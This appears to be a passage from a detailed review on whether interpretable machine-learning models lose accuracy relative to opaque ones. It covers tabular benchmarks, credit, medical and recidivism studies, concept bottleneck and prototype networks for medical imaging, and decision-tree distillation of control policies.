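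This study tested no opaque models, so it doesn't show how much less accurate, if at all, readable models are than opaque ones. It does support the EBM as a first choice among readable methods.

### The EBM's place on a public leaderboard

TabArena, a public leaderboard, is the largest current source on this question. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected its 51 tables by hand from 1,053 candidates, rejecting those that were duplicates, too small or unrepresentative of real prediction problems. They tested most methods with the default settings and 200 random configurations. The developers of the explainable boosting machine (EBM) supplied the range of settings to search for that model.

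The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each method gains or loses rating points according to how often it beats the others, and a gap of Δ points corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the board as it stood on 10 June 2026. The EBM has 1,272 points and LightGBM 1,433, a gap of 161. The formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.40)), or 0.72, so LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 72% of datasets. Logistic and linear regression have 962 points, so the EBM should beat them on about 86%. It should also beat a tuned random forest, which is opaque, on 64%, so opacity does not guarantee greater accuracy. The top single model is TabPFN-3, one of the pretrained models for tables, with 1,673 points and an expected win rate of 91% against the EBM.

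The gap between the EBM and LightGBM depends heavily on tuning. When the board opened in 2025, the EBM had 1,202 Elo points and LightGBM had 1,206 at their default settings. Tuning each method and averaging several tuned versions added 90 points to the EBM and 326 to LightGBM, which put LightGBM 240 points ahead. That gap has since narrowed to 161, but Elo points depend on which other methods are in the pool, and the pool has changed. An analyst who fits both methods once with default settings should see little difference on average, while a team with computing time to spare can get more out of LightGBM.

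Averaging also weakens the case that the EBM is readable. Its rating is for a blend of several EBMs, and an average of their probabilities is no longer a single sum of curves. Averaging the curves instead would give a single sum again, probably with little loss of accuracy.

### Losing often, but by how much?

A model's Elo rating depends on how often it wins, not on the margin. A model that trails by 0.001 in AUC on 72 of 100 tables gets the same rating as one that trails by 0.1 on the same 72. Erickson and colleagues also list scores for each dataset, which show the margins. The table below gives the AUC of the tuned and averaged versions of the models on credit and medical records.

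| Prediction task | Logistic regression | EBM | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on a home-equity credit line | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Serious late payment on consumer credit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Default on a credit card | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 |
| Bad credit risk, small German dataset | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Onset of diabetes | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 |

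LightGBM wins four of these six and ties one, much as the Elo gap would suggest. But its score never differs from the EBM's by as much as 0.01, the margin that Baesens and colleagues treat as negligible. On the German data the difference is 0.009, while each method's score varies by more than 0.02 between random splits. On the home-equity data, the same records used for the two-rule loan model, the EBM and LightGBM have the same score to three decimals.

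The EBM does much worse on some other datasets. Its typical error in predicting the noise of an aircraft wing section was a third larger than LightGBM's. Its AUC in predicting whether a driver would accept a coupon was 0.807 against 0.845. It also did worse on a health dataset about risks in pregnancy, where its log loss, a penalty that is lower for better probabilities, was 0.557 against 0.461.

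Erickson and colleagues measure such gaps by "improvability", the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's. It averaged 14.4% for the EBM and 8.3% for LightGBM. The EBM's average is far from its results on both the home-equity data (about 1%) and the wing data (44%).

The contrast partly fits the idea that simple models do relatively well when outcomes are noisy. Loan default is partly random, whereas the sound of a wing in a wind tunnel follows from its shape and the air speed. The coupon data fit less well, because a driver's choice is surely noisy too. The EBM more likely lost there because the right answer depends on combinations of factors, such as the type of coupon, the time of day and who else is in the car, and an EBM has only a few pair terms to capture them.

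Every TabArena test uses a random split. *Beyond IID* (2026) uses fraud detection to explain why this may be the wrong test. An investigator who looks for fraud among past transactions can test a model on a random part of the records. A bank that wants to stop fraud as it happens needs to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones, because a random split would let the model learn from the future. The paper's benchmark has 142 datasets, many with realistic splits that hold back later periods or whole groups, such as hospitals, for testing. Its 11 methods don't include the EBM, and the only readable ones are linear and logistic regression. Billa and colleagues did test the EBM under shifts, but the shifts were artificial and there were no opaque models for comparison.

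### A study that did find a trade-off

In *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024) predicted daily bicycle traffic in four cities from weather, public holidays, lockdowns and temporary bike lanes. For most types of model, they fitted small, large and tuned versions. They then ranked all the models by how hard they are to read, first by type and then by number of parameters.

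Among the readable models, the less readable ones tended to predict better, with a rank correlation of 0.36 between complexity and accuracy. There was practically no correlation (−0.05) among the opaque models. Even for the readable models, each step down the readability ranking went with a gain of only about 0.004 in R², the share of variation in traffic that a model accounts for.

This is compatible with what Kruschel and colleagues found. A straight line is easier to read than a curve but often predicts worse, as the logistic regression column in the table above also shows. The bicycle data show a trade-off among readable models, which is little evidence about whether the best readable model predicts worse than the best opaque one. The researchers also acknowledge that the ranking is partly a matter of taste, and bicycle counts from four cities are a narrow basis for conclusions about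 patients or defendants.

### Pneumonia: a wrong lesson that test scores reward

In the best-known medical case, researchers in the 1990s trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. A set of readable rules learned from the same records included one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but patients with asthma had survived more often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers could delete that rule, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the neural network had learned, so they decided against using it on patients.

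Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem using a GAM with pair terms, the direct forerunner of today's EBM. On records of 14,199 patients with 46 inputs, the model reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. It also contained the asthma effect, as a negative contribution like the one in the worked example. In its other plots, a history of heart disease or chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk, presumably for the same reason.

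No test on held-back records could have exposed these errors, because the patients in those records had received the same intensive care. A model that scores asthma as protective therefore predicts their deaths better than one that doesn't. The harm would start only when a hospital used the score to send asthmatic patients home. In a case like this AUC measures the wrong thing, and a small loss of AUC may be worth accepting to be able to see the mistake. Someone with medical knowledge still has to look at 46 curves and recognise which of them make no sense, because the curves show patterns in the data but not their causes.

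### Credit: which readable model was the rival?

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe, 15.2% of which ended in default within a year. Logistic regression, the readable benchmark, reached an AUC of 0.734, while a neural network reached 0.792. The gap of 0.058 is large in this field, and a lender could easily see it as the performance lost by choosing a readable model.

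The comparison did not include a GAM, though. In the leaderboard results above, much of the gap between logistic regression and LightGBM came from fitting curves, which an EBM can also do. On the three credit datasets other than the small German one, the EBM closed at least nine tenths of that gap. If the same held for this lender, a GAM would end up within about 0.006 of the neural network. Nobody knows whether it would, because combinations of inputs may matter more in the lender's data than in the public datasets.

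The benchmark's Brier score also looks weak. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The benchmark scores 0.162, but a lender who ignored the applications and gave everyone the portfolio's default rate of 15.2% would score 0.152 × 0.848 = 0.129. Either the logistic regression's probabilities are badly calibrated or the test sample contained more defaults than the portfolio.

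Alcarva mainly studies fairness, on which the readable model did somewhat better than the neural network, though not well. The disparate-impact ratio is the rate at which a disadvantaged group gets favourable decisions divided by the rate for everyone else, so 1 means equal rates. It was 0.67 for the logistic regression, even though that model had no access to sensitive attributes, and 0.58 for the neural network. Reweighting the training cases raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011. Someone who reads every weight in a logistic regression can still miss that several harmless-looking inputs together stand in for ethnicity or class.

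### Courts: a short formula and a change of state

A simple model with two inputs seems to predict whether a defendant will offend again about as well as more complex models do. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared models on the records of about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where courts had used COMPAS. A logistic regression using only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. COMPAS and an opaque classifier with seven inputs were each right about 65% of the time. Records like these probably limit how accurately any model can predict reoffending.

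Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), including Rudin, ran a broader test in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction*. They used records from Broward County and Kentucky to predict six types of offence over two periods. Several readable models, including EBMs and short points tables, did about as well as the opaque ones. They also did better than COMPAS and the Arnold Public Safety Assessment, a points table already used in US courts.

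The researchers then tested models trained in one place on data from the other. Both opaque and readable models performed worse, and the researchers advise fitting a separate model for each location and updating it over time. Places differ in how police make arrests and how completely courts record them, so the same number of earlier charges can mean different things in two states.

This finding also weakens the comparison with COMPAS. Researchers trained their own models on defendants from Broward County, while COMPAS is used in many jurisdictions. Some of the new models' lead may therefore come from local training. A fairer test would be to fit a short readable formula on data from one state and compare it with COMPAS in another.

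### One method, many fitted models

The EBM is a strong general method. On many medical and credit records, its AUC comes within 0.01 of that of a well-tuned opaque model. But each application needs its own curves, so a fitted EBM is not a general model. The move between Florida and Kentucky shows that a model may need refitting even when it has the right columns.

Refitting takes little computing time. In tests by Erickson and colleagues, the EBM took about five seconds per thousand rows at its default settings. Checking the new curves takes more work, and someone has to do it after each refit, as the doctors did with asthma. Choosing a method in advance is also difficult. Billa and colleagues tried to predict which readable method would do best on a table from its size, balance and other measurable traits. This worked fairly well for numerical outcomes but failed for yes-or-no outcomes,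 so an analyst with a new medical or court dataset has to try several methods.

A court system could put both states into one EBM by adding a column for the state and a pair term between that column and every other input. With ten other inputs, a reader would have to check 20 curves for two states and 500 for all 50, and the 50-state model would amount to 50 separate state models stored together.

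## Can a model that reads images or body signals be interpretable without losing accuracy?

A sum of curves works for a patient chart because each column, unlike a single pixel, means something to a reader. *Mammo-FM* (Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) resizes mammograms to 1,520 by 912 pixels, so an EBM fitted to them would need nearly 1.4 million curves. A lump ten pixels further to the left would also change different pixels. Waveforms have the same problem. In an electrocardiogram, which might contain 500 readings per second, the thousandth reading can fall on the peak of a heartbeat in one patient and between two beats in another.

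A neural network avoids this problem by learning features that respond to a pattern wherever it occurs, but these features usually have no names. Designers who want a readable model therefore leave the early layers opaque and make a later layer readable, either by tying it to named concepts or by having it compare the input with stored training examples. A person can then follow the computation from that layer to the output, but not from the pixels to that layer.

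### A layer of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from an image and then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built one for knee X-rays in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Each of their 36,369 cases had a radiologist's grade for arthritis severity, from 0 to 3, and ratings of ten signs that doctors use to decide the grade, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

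The model has two parts. The concept encoder g is an ordinary image network with one layer cut down to ten outputs, one per sign. The predictor f turns those ten numbers into a grade, so for an X-ray x the output is

ŷ = f(g(x)).

Nothing else from the image reaches f. Changing the bone-spur score changes the grade, so a radiologist can correct the model during use.

Training involves two losses. The task loss measures the error in the grade, and the concept loss measures the error in the signs. Suppose the true grade is 2 and the model outputs 1, while the true bone-spur rating is 2 and the model outputs 1.5. The squared errors are 1 and 0.25. Joint training minimises

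task loss + λ × (sum of concept losses),

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With λ = 1 the total is 1.25. With λ = 0.01 it is 1.0025, so training has almost no reason to fix the bone-spur score. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary opaque network.

Independent training teaches the encoder to match the radiologists' ratings and, separately, teaches the predictor to compute grades from those same ratings. The two parts are connected only when the model is in use. Sequential training fits the encoder first and then trains the predictor on the encoder's outputs, so the predictor can adjust to the encoder's usual mistakes.

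Koh and colleagues also trained models to recognise 200 bird species from 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour as concepts.

| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Concept bottleneck, sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Concept bottleneck, joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Opaque network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
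| Opaque network, also trained to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The joint bottleneck is slightly better than the plain opaque network on knees and 2.4 percentage points worse on birds. The network in the last row is a fairer comparison, because an opaque network can also learn from the extra information in the concept labels. Compared with that network, the bottleneck is better on knees by only 0.007, which is less than the variation between training runs, and worse on birds by 3.7 percentage points.

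Knees suit this design because doctors define the grade largely by those ten signs. Koh and colleagues also analyse a simple linear case with d inputs, k concepts and very many training examples. Excess error here means error above the unavoidable minimum, and the result is

(excess error of the bottleneck) / (excess error of the direct model) ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_Y² is the noise in the outcome and σ_C² the noise in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and an outcome ten times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is at most 1.1/11, or a tenth. Concepts therefore help most when they are few and reliable and the outcome is noisy. Knee X-rays are far from linear, but the sequential bottleneck did match the opaque network with about a quarter of the training data. The saving has a price, since a radiologist has to rate ten signs on every training image.

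Looking for the concepts in an opaque network after training works less well than training a network to predict them. Simple linear readouts fitted to the opaque knee network gave estimates of the signs that had an average correlation of 0.72 with the radiologists' ratings, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck model.

The knee model uses a small three-layer network to predict the grade from the signs, so even this step is not a simple weighted sum. Replacing that network with a single linear layer left accuracy about the same, but later corrections to the signs helped less.

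### Classifying by resemblance

A prototype network needs no concept labels. It compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and adds up the similarity scores. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li et al., 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, which was also tested on images of birds.

The early layers divide an image into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and describe each patch with a list of numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length. For each prototype, the network finds the squared distance d to every patch and converts it into a similarity,

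log((d + 1) / (d + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant. With ε = 0.0001, a patch identical to the prototype scores 9.2, and a patch at distance 1 scores 0.7. Only the best-matching patch counts. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.5 against a stored woodpecker head and the wing 4.4 against a stored wing. The network multiplies each similarity by a weight, adds the results for each species and picks the species with the highest total.

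Training starts by moving patches and prototypes so that every image has some patch close to a prototype of its own species, while prototypes of other species stay far away. The software then replaces each prototype, which is only a list of numbers at this point, with the nearest patch from a training image of its species so that people can look at it. Finally, the software refits the weights and pushes those that link a prototype to the wrong species towards zero.

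Chen, Li and colleagues added prototypes to six base networks. Accuracy rose for two of them, by up to 2.9 percentage points, and fell for four, by up to 3.5. A combination of three ProtoPNets reached 84.8% accuracy, close to the best opaque models then available. That comparison favors the interpretable models, because combining opaque networks usually improves them too. With ten prototypes per species in each network, the combination also starts with 6,000 prototypes to inspect.

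A stored patch shows where the network found a resemblance but not which feature matched, such as colour, texture or shape. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents each prototype as several training patches, so a viewer can notice what they share, such as a shade of blue. Its networks had comparable accuracy on standard datasets. The general approach also extends to waveforms, and researchers have tested a prototype-based model with clinicians who read EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity).

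### The edge of a breast mass

Mammography is harder than bird recognition because datasets are small and a network can pick up irrelevant clues, such as the type of machine. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) first trained a plain ProtoPNet on mammograms from Duke University's hospitals. Its validation accuracy was high, but the prototypes responded to medically irrelevant regions.

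The team, which included Rudin, then asked a radiologist to mark the relevant parts of the mass's edge on 30 training images. They added a penalty for any prototype that responded outside the marked parts. They also averaged the best 5% of patches instead of taking only the best one. The final model has 11 prototypes for three kinds of edge: circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) and spiculated (with radiating spikes).

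The model first scores the three kinds of edge and then computes the risk of cancer from those scores alone:

m = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated,

probability of cancer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m − 155)/100)).

With made-up scores of −10, −5 and 20, m is 160 + 50 + 120 = 330 and the probability is 85%. A radiologist who disagrees can check whether the spiculated score is too high and look at the stored patches that produced it.

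| AUC on the test images | Kind of edge | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.951 | 0.84 |
| Opaque network (VGG-16) | 0.947 | 0.87 |
| Radiologists' estimates | – | 0.91 |

The interpretable model matches the opaque network at classifying the kind of edge, but its AUC for cancer is 0.03 lower. Both results are imprecise because the test sets had only 78 and 75 images, respectively. The 95% confidence interval for the interpretable model's cancer AUC runs from 0.74 to 0.94, which is consistent with either equal accuracy or a serious loss of accuracy. The researchers also chose the version of the opaque network that did best on the test images, which somewhat inflates its results. The opaque network may also have gained a little from clues such as breast density, which hints at the patient's age.

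Barnett and colleagues also measured how much of the area each model responded to most strongly lay within the lesion. The figure was 94% for IAIA-BL and 45% or 53% for VGG-16, depending on the post-hoc method used to map the area. Such maps may not match the network's computation. Even for IAIA-BL, only 41% of the area lay on the exact parts of the edge that the radiologist had marked.

### Comparing left with right

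*AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, compares an interpretable model with Mirai, one of the strongest opaque models for breast cancer risk. Mirai is a neural network trained on mammograms from 56,786 patients that predicts the chance of cancer over the next one to five years. In the study, Mirai always predicted low risk when one breast in the images was a mirror copy of the other, even if the copied breast contained a visible lesion, so it evidently relies on differences between the two sides.

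AsymMirai keeps the image layers that Mirai uses and discards the rest. It lines up the left and right breast, measures how much their features differ at each location, and takes the largest difference in each of two standard views. It averages those two numbers to get the risk score. A doctor can see the region behind the score as a box on the mammogram, but can't tell how the breasts differ there because the features being compared remain opaque.

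| Years ahead | Patients | AsymMirai AUC | Mirai AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

All three differences are statistically significant and four to five times the 0.01 that Baesens and colleagues treat as negligible in lending, although the paper describes the performance as similar. The design probably also favoured AsymMirai, the interpretable model, because it was trained on other patients from the same Emory University collection used for the test, whereas Mirai was trained elsewhere. On the other hand, Mirai makes a separate prediction for each year, while AsymMirai uses one score for all five.

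The visible box does help diagnose errors. Donnelly and colleagues show three false alarms in which the box or the map around it pointed to an obvious cause, such as a badly positioned breast or an implant missing from one view. Mirai had also rated two of those three patients as high risk, without any sign of why. When the box stayed in nearly the same place from one screening to the next, AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.92. Only 183 patients with enough follow-up met this condition, so the result is weak evidence about screening in general. Both models were less accurate for African American patients than for white patients, with an AUC gap of 0.10 for AsymMirai and 0.08 for Mirai.

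Later systems have reused the left-right comparison as one component. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) builds it into a network that follows a patient over several screenings and gives more weight to a difference that persists in one place. Ghosh and colleagues built versions of both Mirai and AsymMirai on a new image encoder, which they had pretrained on 821,326 mammograms paired with text, mostly radiologists' reports. The encoder is also used for diagnosis and report writing, so it is general within mammography. Their system can highlight the sentence in a patient's report that best corresponds to the region behind the risk score. The score comes from the images and would not change if the sentence were deleted, so the sentence is closer to a post-hoc explanation than to a readable part of the model.

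### Another hospital, another pattern

Named concepts might also help a model generalize, because pneumonia looks much the same in any hospital, while scanners and film labels vary. Koh and colleagues tested this with bird images, pasting each species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffling the backgrounds for the test. The opaque network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. The bottleneck made fewer errors because many species share a concept such as black wings, so it appeared against many backgrounds during training.

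*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The concepts in its model, KnoBo (short for "knowledge-enhanced bottlenecks"), are 150 questions such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?", which a language model proposes after reading passages from PubMed, a database of medical papers. For each question, a second language model labels existing X-ray reports by whether the answer is yes, and those labels train a small classifier to answer the question from the image. A linear layer then turns the 150 answers into a diagnosis. During training, a penalty discourages any weight whose sign contradicts medical knowledge, such as one that counts a collapsed lung as evidence of health.

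KnoBo uses the same 150 questions for all ten chest datasets, and only the final linear layer needs refitting. It uses a second set for the ten skin datasets. KnoBo is therefore more general than a model with concepts chosen for one dataset, though only within one type of image.

In half of the datasets, a misleading pattern in the training data changes in the test data. In one, all the training images of sick patients come from one hospital and all those of healthy patients from another, and the hospitals are swapped in the test images. Others do the same with age, sex, race or the patient's position. The remaining datasets are split at random. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

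| Model | Chest, same pattern | Chest, reversed | Chest, random split | Skin, same pattern | Skin, reversed | Skin, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, fully retrained (ViT-L/14) | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Opaque features, linear final layer | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| Opaque, trained on the concept data | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
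| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Bottleneck plus opaque bypass (PCBM-h) | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |

On random splits, KnoBo nearly matches the best fully opaque model on chest X-rays but scores 6.2 points lower on skin images. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap on skin images to poorer training data for the concepts. They had 377,110 chest X-rays with doctors' reports but had to use machine-written captions for 56,590 skin images.

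When the pattern reverses, KnoBo is far more accurate than the opaque models, but a large lead doesn't always make it useful. These tasks have two equally common answers, so guessing would be right half the time. A model that scores 17% does worse than guessing because it has learned the misleading pattern. In the chest test with reversed hospitals, KnoBo's accuracy was 52.3% and ViT-L/14's was 0.1%. KnoBo avoided the misleading pattern there, but it was barely better than guessing and so of no use to a patient. In the skin test with reversed hospitals, it did much better, with 77.5% against 10.0%.

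The model in the table's third row helps separate the effect of medical knowledge from that of readability, because it is opaque but trained on the same concept data as KnoBo. On chest X-rays under reversal, KnoBo outperforms ViT-L/14 by 42 points and the opaque model outperforms it by 38, so nearly all of the robustness gain there could come from the concept data. On skin images, the opaque model achieves half of KnoBo's gain, which leaves a larger role for the bottleneck.

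In practice, moving a model to another hospital rarely reverses a pattern completely, so the experiment is a stress test and doesn't predict how much accuracy the model would lose there.

### What else a concept score can carry

A concept bottleneck is interpretable only if each score measures the concept it is named after. Two medical students rated a sample of KnoBo's chest questions on a scale from 1 to 4. The questions averaged 3.70 for relevance to diagnosis but 2.77 for whether anyone could verify the answer from the image. If a concept is barely visible, its score must draw on other information in the image.

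Leakage occurs when that other information helps to determine the output. For example, a knee model might give one patient a bone-spur score of 0.71 and another 0.74, which a reader would take to mean "probably a bone spur" in both cases. But if the encoder gives slightly higher scores to X-rays with a blurred joint line, and blur is more common in severe arthritis, the predictor can use the difference to grade the arthritis. The grade becomes more accurate, but the stated reason for it leaves out the blur.

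Joint training encourages concept scores to carry information beyond the signs they are named for, because the error in the grade also shapes the scores. Koh and colleagues trained a knee model jointly with λ = 0.01, then replaced its predicted signs with the radiologists' true ratings. The error in the grades rose slightly, when it should have fallen if the scores had measured only the named signs. With the other training schemes, substituting two true ratings reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

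The jointly trained model misidentified 19.9% of birds and the sequentially trained model 24.3%, yet they predicted the attributes about equally well, with errors of 3.1% and 3.4%. The joint model may have learned better features, or its scores may carry extra information about the species. Concept accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, since it depends only on whether each score falls on the correct side of a cut-off. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), a critique that uses the same knee and bird data, reports that its results depend heavily on the choice of λ.

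Separate training removes the direct incentive. Barnett and colleagues finished training the edge scores in IAIA-BL before training the model on any cancer labels and did not adjust them afterwards, so the cancer labels cannot have shaped the scores. A score with decimals can still carry incidental information, as the example with the blurred joint shows. Rounding every score to yes or no would leave less room for that information, but would also discard the difference between a small and a large bone spur. Gao and colleagues describe designs that instead represent each concept by a list of numbers, which captures more nuance but leaves more room for information that the concept's name does not cover.

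Another remedy is to check which part of the image each score comes from. In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tie every concept to a region of the image, so a doctor can see whether the evidence for a finding lies in the right place. On medical images, their model performed about as well as standard concept bottleneck models, but this result does not show how it compares with opaque models. A score from the right region could also contain information beyond the concept it is named for.

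A model with clean concept scores may still rely on a shortcut. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method that trains a bottleneck with few concepts to imitate an opaque model, and one of its tests uses skin images. The paper warns that if the opaque model relies on a shortcut, a faithful imitation may reproduce it without exposing it. An automated agent names the concepts, and the paper recommends that a person review the names before anyone uses the model for important decisions.

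### A way around the bottleneck

When the list of concepts is incomplete, a strict bottleneck discards useful information. A side channel restores it by letting the predictor use unnamed features of the image as well as the concept scores. Accuracy often recovers, but the concepts then account for only part of the output. Correcting a concept score also becomes unreliable, because the side channel may still contain the model's own estimate of that concept.

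PCBM-h, in the last row of the chest and skin table, uses KnoBo's list of concepts and adds an opaque correction. On random splits it outperforms KnoBo by 1.6 points on chest X-rays and 3.6 on skin. When the pattern reverses, its accuracy falls to 30.6% on chest X-rays and 52.0% on skin, within 0.1 points of a linear layer on the opaque features. With the correction, the model regained the accuracy of an opaque model but also became as vulnerable to the reversal. PCBM-h also detects the concepts differently, by matching images with text, so the comparison with KnoBo doesn't isolate the effect of the correction.

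Adversarial training can limit the damage from the side channel. A second network learns to predict the concepts from the side channel, and training penalises the side channel whenever the prediction is correct. Gao and colleagues report that designers of concept layers for language models use this technique. Corrections to a concept become more reliable because less information about that concept can bypass its score. The side channel still carries information that matches no named concept, and this information affects the output even though nobody can interpret it.

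### Are general vision models easier or harder to read?

Many recent medical systems are built on foundation models for images. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared how readable the features are in four of these models and in two older networks trained on labelled photographs. The comparison used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They showed participants images that strongly activate a feature, with heat maps of where it responds. Some participants then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to respond, while others described the feature in words.

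In earlier studies, people chose which of two images activates a feature, and they could often do this by elimination. When Colin and colleagues repeated that test with uninformative example images, participants were still right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, when guessing should give 50%. Comparing raw scores between networks was therefore unfair. In the new test, a click on a spot of average activity scores 50 and a click on the strongest spot scores 100. If average activity lies at the 80th percentile of an image's pixels, a click at the 90th percentile is halfway between average and strongest, so it scores 75.

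| Model | Finding the feature (50 is chance) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs, small (ViT-S) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Labelled photographs, larger (ViT-B) | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, an older network of the same size, at both finding and describing features. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores in the first two columns, so their confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a model.

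Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and how well the models classified images, outlined objects or grouped the parts of an object. They conclude that capability and interpretability are largely unrelated and that there is no trade-off between them. The evidence for this is weak because, with only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to count as significant. For classifying and outlining, all six correlations were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, which would also fit a moderate trade-off that the study was too small to detect.

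The clearest pattern was that people understood features better when the features responded to a small area, such as a wheel, than when they responded faintly across a whole scene. The correlation between how concentrated features were and the score for finding them was 0.91. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on this measure and was one of the most capable models in the comparison. It is only a partial exception, because it remained 6.4 points below ViT-B, and the study did not test whether training for local features reduces accuracy.

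## Can the systems that steer vehicles and run machines be interpretable by design?

A moving machine needs a new action many times a second, whereas a diagnosis is a single output. The rule that picks each action is called a control policy. It takes the current state, such as a car's position and speed, and returns an action, such as a steering angle. Engineers often train policies by reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts in a simulator, receives a reward after each step and gradually changes to increase its return, the total reward over one run. Many of the strongest policies are neural networks, which are opaque.

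A standard test is cart-pole, in which the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn. In the usual version, each step with the pole upright earns one point, up to 500.

### Why a policy is harder to read than a prediction

In control, each action helps to determine the next state, whereas a loan model's mistake about one applicant doesn't change the next applicant's record. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPOT* that one cannot simply fit a decision tree to a fixed table of states and actions, because changing the tree also changes which states occur. Demirović (2025) notes in *Transparent AI by Design* that there are usually no correct answers to copy either. In a pole-balancing task, for example, a simulator shows how long the pole stayed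 up, but not which push was right at each moment.

A controller that acts 50 times a second makes 30,000 decisions in ten minutes, and nobody can review them before they take effect. People therefore have to understand the policy in advance, including how it behaves in rare states. If one decision in a thousand is wrong, the controller will make 30 errors in those ten minutes, and any of them could put the machine in a state that training hardly covered. Time for review can also be short in slower systems. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes railway control rooms where staff may have only minutes to reschedule a train, and where one local change can affect traffic across the network.

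### Copying a neural network into a tree

One approach is distillation, which trains a simple model to imitate a complex one. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a widely used method for distilling policies into decision trees.

VIPER starts with a trained network, the teacher. The teacher controls the simulator for a few runs while the software records every state and the teacher's action. A standard algorithm then fits a decision tree to these records. Next the tree takes control, makes mistakes and reaches states that the teacher never visited. The software records what the teacher would have done there, adds this to the data and fits a new tree. After many rounds, the software keeps the best tree.

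Some mistakes matter far more than others. Let V(s) be the return the teacher expects from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) the return if the first action is a and the teacher acts from then on. If the tree π chooses the action π(s), the mistake costs

V(s) − Q(s, π(s)).

Bastani and colleagues prove that the expected sum of these losses along the tree's path equals the difference in return between the teacher and the tree. They also construct a task in which a student that disagrees with the teacher at only one step receives no reward, while a student that disagrees at all but one step receives almost the full reward.

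VIPER therefore weights each state by how many points the worst possible action would lose. Suppose a wrong push loses one point when the pole is upright and 145 points when it is about to fall. The second state then appears 145 times as often in the training data, so the tree uses its limited number of tests mainly on states where a mistake loses the most points.

On the video game Pong, a tree with 769 nodes earned the maximum score of 21, the same as the network. Without the weights, a tree needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score. The tree received positions and speeds, though, while the network worked from the screen image, so the equal scores don't show whether a tree could play from images. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, the tree had 9,757 nodes and a return of 4,014, about 4% below the network's 4,189.

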